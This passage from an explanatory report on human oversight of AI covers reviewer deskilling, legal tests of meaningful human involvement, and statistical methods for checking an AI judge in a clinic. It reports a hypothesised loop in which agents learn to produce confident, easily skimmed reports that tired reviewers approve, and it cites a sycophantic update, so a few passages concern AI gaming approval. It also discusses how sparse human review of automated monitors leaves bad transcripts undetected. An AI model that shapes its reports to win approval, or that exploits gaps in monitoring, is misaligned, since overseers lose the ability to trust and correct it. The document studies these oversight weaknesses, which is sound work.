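Working with AI may also weaken a person's ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The ASCO Post.

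*Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

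| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

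The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

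AI oversight is usually more like the Polish arrangement, because reviewers keep using the AI judge while handling some cases alone. It is unknown whether a nurse's ability to recognise flattery would fade as the ability to spot a growth on a screen may have.

### When a reviewer protects the system

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that a weak reviewer isn't necessarily better than none. He argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should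 then be able to review the agency's case.

His argument is most convincing when the reviewer can't correct the fault. The doctors in the American care-management programme, for example, could do little about software that ranked patients by cost. His argument is less convincing against an arrangement like the Swedish breast screening trial, where researchers measured how well radiologists and AI did together. Green's demand for evidence would have favoured the trial and exposed the doctors' weak review.

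A human reviewer can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them ignores how the system had prepared them for that moment. A nurse who approves 400 chatbot replies a shift could be in a similar position if one of the replies causes harm, because she signed off on it.

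Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI wears down the attention, critical thinking and expertise that overseeing it requires. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking plans, tools and consequences that arrive faster than they can read.

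Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve reports that sound confident and are easy to skim, agents may learn to write more of them without anyone intending it, which would make the next review less careful. The sycophantic ChatGPT update shows that user approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but they present the full loop as a risk, not as something they have observed. The evidence for lasting skill loss is also weaker than their thesis suggests, as the colonoscopy studies show.

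Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs authorisation for actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, although the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may reflect some adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, and reply that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers could reinforce the behaviour that alignment was supposed to remove.

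### Restoring independent review

Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's advice can help keep that judgment real. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. The Swedish screening trial followed the same principle by having radiologists read each scan first. But this order requires the person to do the work the machine was meant to save.

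Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestions about food. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with adding only an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that lets reviewers choose the design they like best may end up with the least effective one. Showing only the machine's evidence, without its verdict, also helped new raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

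Training seems to work better when trainees see the machine fail. In a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience a diagnostic aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the researchers doubted that this would remove the risk completely.

Reducing the number of decisions may help too. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one in the same appointment. Busy appointments differ in other ways, so the reminders may not explain the whole drop. But testers of Claude Code also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions together, taking breaks, and regularly doing the underlying task without AI. They also recommend keeping reviewers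 separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. Employers could monitor how fast reviewers work and how often they object, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

Banks argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) that professionals build expertise partly by consulting one another, and that an AI system's apparent certainty may discourage them from asking colleagues. Two nurses who discuss a borderline reply might notice something that neither would have noticed working alone with a score.

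Most of these experiments were short. They show that people can review more independently for an afternoon, but they are weaker evidence that people would still do so three months into a repetitive job. A better screen design also doesn't give reviewers the authority to say no.

### How the law tests for real involvement

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks used these scores when deciding whether to lend.

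The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it didn't matter that people at the banks may have been involved, because a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because a bank usually can't explain how an agency calculated a score, and the agency could have said that it hadn't made any decision.

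This test is based on what happens in practice instead of who signs the letter. It doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took its account of how lenders behave from the referring German court. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is also ambiguous evidence, since a careful lender might have good reason to refuse nearly everyone with a poor score.

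British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test is in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which the law firm Magrath lists as in force since 5 February 2026. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The government can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

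The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who signs fifty denials in ten seconds would probably fail this test. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also distinguishes involvement during a decision from a review afterwards, so an automated refusal is still automated even if the applicant can appeal to a person.

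Section 80 sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Someone who clicks through a batch of denials has that opportunity, so a procedure that fails the ordinary test could pass this one.

Organisations can avoid the duties attached to automated decisions by claiming meaningful human involvement, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's summary of the ICO's March 2026 report.

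Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates system design rather than individual decisions. It covers only high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Developers must build them so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their outputs, and intervene.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. DLA Piper gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws.

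Even where Article 14 applies, the power to override a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum time for reviewing each case. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although both start from the match the machine proposed.

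## How can a proposed division be tested before anyone relies on it?

Suppose a clinic wants to check its chatbot's replies about antidepressants before patients see them. An AI judge will score each reply on ten criteria, a program will add up the points and block replies that score too low, and a nurse will decide the cases where the judge's confidence is low. The clinic can test much of this plan on old conversations before launch.

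### Comparing whole verdicts with recombined ones

The clinic can begin by asking nurses to read 200 complete conversations and say whether each reply was acceptable. The nurses shouldn't see the ten criteria first, because seeing them would influence what the nurses look for. The clinic then compares the nurses' verdicts with the program's totals. If the two differ mainly on conversations with signs of mania, the criteria probably leave something out. If the program passes replies that failed one serious criterion, the weights are probably wrong.

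The same comparison can help the clinic choose a rule for combining the answers. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), an AI judge compared research ideas overall and on each quality separately. Adding up the separate scores with equal weights picked the same winner as the overall verdict in 145 of 180 judgments, while using only the top three qualities did so in 170. The same kind of AI judgment produced both verdicts, so this shows consistency rather than agreement with people.

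Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't reliably increase agreement between people and AI. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared human and AI scores for student essays, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters was 0.44 for the overall score and between 0.36 and 0.50 for the separate criteria. Strict rules for combining the criterion scores, such as calling an essay better only if it is at least as good on every criterion, tended to lower agreement.

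The comparison needs enough cases to reveal uncommon faults. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three people gave 20 AI outputs overall scores to check the scores from a checklist. The design is sensible, but a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects one output in twenty.

When the two verdicts differ, the whole verdict may be the wrong one. Asgari and colleagues tested this kind of verdict on security reports. When an AI judge was asked for a single free-form verdict, it passed between 75% and 100% of the reports with a missing finding, depending on the model, while hand-written checks caught all of them. A nurse reading quickly could make the same mistake, so somebody has to reread the disputed conversations.

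Comparing AI judges with each other is not a substitute for comparing them with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying rubrics without human labels. On a collection of summaries, the method made the AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

### When the people also disagree

If two nurses at a clinic agree on only 80% of conversations, the clinic can't expect a program to match either nurse's judgments on 95%. A fairer test is to replace one nurse with the program and check whether agreement within the group drops noticeably.

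*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. It needs at least three human verdicts on each case, though the same people needn't judge every case. The test repeatedly draws a random set of cases and a few human verdicts on each, swaps one of those verdicts for the machine's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If agreement among the humans, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.60, agreement in the mixed group may fall to 0.56. The clinic could use the program's recombined verdict as the machine's verdict.

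About 100 cases are often enough to run the test. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each model used its best instructions. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement among humans is at least 0.2. Of the three slurs in the moderation study, only the b-word would have met that threshold, and narrowly.

A machine can pass this test while disagreeing badly with a minority of raters, because the test compares it with a typical rater. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of raters when the aim is to represent every group. The clinic might run it once with nurses and once with former patients.

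Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from the form they fill in. A nurse who thinks "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are both defensible still has to tick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their test on toxic comments, the usual methods selected an AI judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for this ambiguity.

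### Sampling what the machine cleared

The plan sends only doubtful cases to a nurse, so nobody would read the replies that the AI judge confidently passed. The clinic should have someone read a random sample of those replies, much as lawyers test the documents their software set aside, because the escalated cases can't show what the judge misses. Someone should also read a sample of the escalated cases to check whether the nurse decides well and whether those cases needed her.

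If a share *p* of the cleared replies are bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so if the sample contains no bad replies, the upper limit on *p* is about 1% at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for calculating this limit. If none of *n* patients had complications, the upper limit on the complication rate is roughly 3/*n*.

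An upper limit of 1% on the rate of missed problems is weak assurance for a large system. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. If staff also read 300 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, they still couldn't rule out 500,000 bad ones a week. The true number might be far lower, but to show that fewer than one in 100,000 is bad, staff would have to read about 300,000 and find nothing wrong.

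A random sample can also easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of the clinic's cleared replies go to pregnant women, and half of those are dangerous because the judge ignores pregnancy. Then only 0.5% of all cleared replies are dangerous for this reason, and a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. If the clinic can identify the cleared replies that went to pregnant women, it would do better to draw a separate sample of 300 from those.

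All these figures hold only if the person reading the sample recognises every bad reply. If she notices only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 leaves an upper limit of about 2% on the rate of bad replies.

### Correcting the machine's count with a few human labels

The clinic may also want to know how many of the chatbot's replies are bad overall. Counting the AI judge's verdicts gives a precise answer that may be wrong, and counting a few hundred human verdicts gives an unbiased but imprecise one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. For a simple rate, the formula is:

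estimated rate = machine's rate on the large set − (machine's rate on the human-labelled sample − human rate on that sample)

Suppose the AI judge marks 25% of 100,000 replies as failing. Nurses label another 500, chosen at random, and fail 110 of them, or 22%. The judge fails 120 of the same 500, or 24%, so it overstates the failure rate by two percentage points. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is therefore 25 − 2 = 23%.

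Using the judge alongside the nurses' labels makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge failed 20 replies that the nurses passed and passed 10 that the nurses failed. The margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the nurses' labels alone. Without the judge, the clinic would need roughly 1,400 human labels to match that precision.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the human-labelled cases are a random sample. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. If nurses would fail only 4% of replies and the judge still disagreed with them on 30 in 500, the margin of error would be about 2.1 points, compared with 1.7 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving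 the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. For rare harms, the clinic therefore needs a very accurate judge before the method saves much human work.

The clinic also mustn't use the same 500 replies both to improve the judge and to correct its count. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data like this makes the machine's errors look smaller than they are and the margin of error too narrow. The method also corrects only the total, so it doesn't help a patient whose reply the judge wrongly blocked.

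### Checking the reviewers with known cases

The clinic next needs to know whether the nurse would notice the judge's mistakes. Asking how confident she feels won't show this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

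A better test is to plant replies that the clinic already knows are bad. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of travellers' bags. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted a fake threat, and those whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. If the nurse catches 40 of 50 planted replies, her catch rate for replies of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%.

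Planted cases can also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and told them afterwards where it was. False alarms did not rise significantly. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the planted targets. A nurse who reviews planted replies with a missing referral may therefore learn to look for missing referrals without getting any better at noticing flattery.

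The planted cases also have to be realistic. Screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* described inserted images that looked artificial or showed weapons where no terrorist would put them. A nurse who can recognise a planted reply may get a high score without reading the others carefully. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

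The clinic should also have the nurse record her own verdict before she sees the judge's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' independent estimates with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's estimate. On average, the pathologists moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, so someone who first said 40% and then saw 60% would typically settle on about 50%. They moved towards it whether doing so made their answer better or worse.

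Recording a first verdict lets the clinic count how often the nurse changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often she changes a wrong answer to a right one. The clinic can also compare how often she overrules the judge with how often the judge is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this comparison and argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing. If the judge is wrong on 20 of 400 replies and the nurse overrules two, she has missed at least 18 mistakes.

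### Choosing the division from measured responses

Measurements like these can also help the clinic decide where to divide the work. Trying every possible division would take too many experiments, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how often people are right at each level of AI confidence and use the results to predict how well other divisions would work.

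In their first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI's estimate. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The predicted best division therefore lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the rest, along with its estimate.

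A second experiment tested the predictions on new participants.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped slightly, but showing people the AI's estimates for their cases made almost no difference. People did worse on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time.

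The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys. This assumption wasn't quite true, since people without help did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. But the errors were small, and the method lets a designer update the division when the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, people's share of the statements would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. The best division would be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone.

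That last gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol contradicted the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12 of them.

### Treating appeals as evidence

Some faults appear only after launch, when patients can point out information the judge lacked. The clinic should let patients contest a blocked reply and, when an appeal succeeds, record which part of the judgment failed. Suppose 40 appeals succeed in a month, and 25 of them depend on something the patient said in an earlier conversation that the judge never received. More careful nurses wouldn't fix this, so the clinic would have to give the judge the earlier conversations or send those cases to someone who can ask the patient.

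Appeals are better for finding a kind of mistake than for measuring how common it is, because many people never complain. Once the clinic has found the fault, it can estimate how often it happens by checking a random sample of cases with the same feature. The person hearing appeals also has to be free to depart from the original rule, which the second doctor at Cigna apparently was not free to do.

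Appeals also reveal only one kind of mistake. A patient has a reason to object when the system blocks a reply, but probably not when it clears a flattering one, so the clinic still has to look for wrongly cleared replies itself.

### Who may set the standard

Some appeals will dispute the standard itself. The patients' advocate might accept every fact in the record and still reject the criterion about referral. None of these tests can settle that dispute, because each one assumes a standard. The nurses' whole verdicts reflect their own standard, and somebody decided which planted replies were bad.

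Testing can at least show how often the dispute changes a verdict. The clinic could have a psychiatrist and the advocate each apply their own standard to the same 500 conversations. If they reach different verdicts on three, the clinic might reasonably launch before they settle the dispute. If they differ on 150, the choice of standard will probably affect more patients than correcting the judge's errors.

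A vote among raters doesn't remove the choice either. Suppose 40 of 100 people think that a reply steered a woman away from her doctor. The reply passes if the clinic's cut-off for failing a reply is at least 50% of raters objecting, but fails if the cut-off is 30%. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off "a policy determination". Asking another thousand people would make the 40% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which cut-off is right or whether the clinic, its patients or a regulator should choose it.
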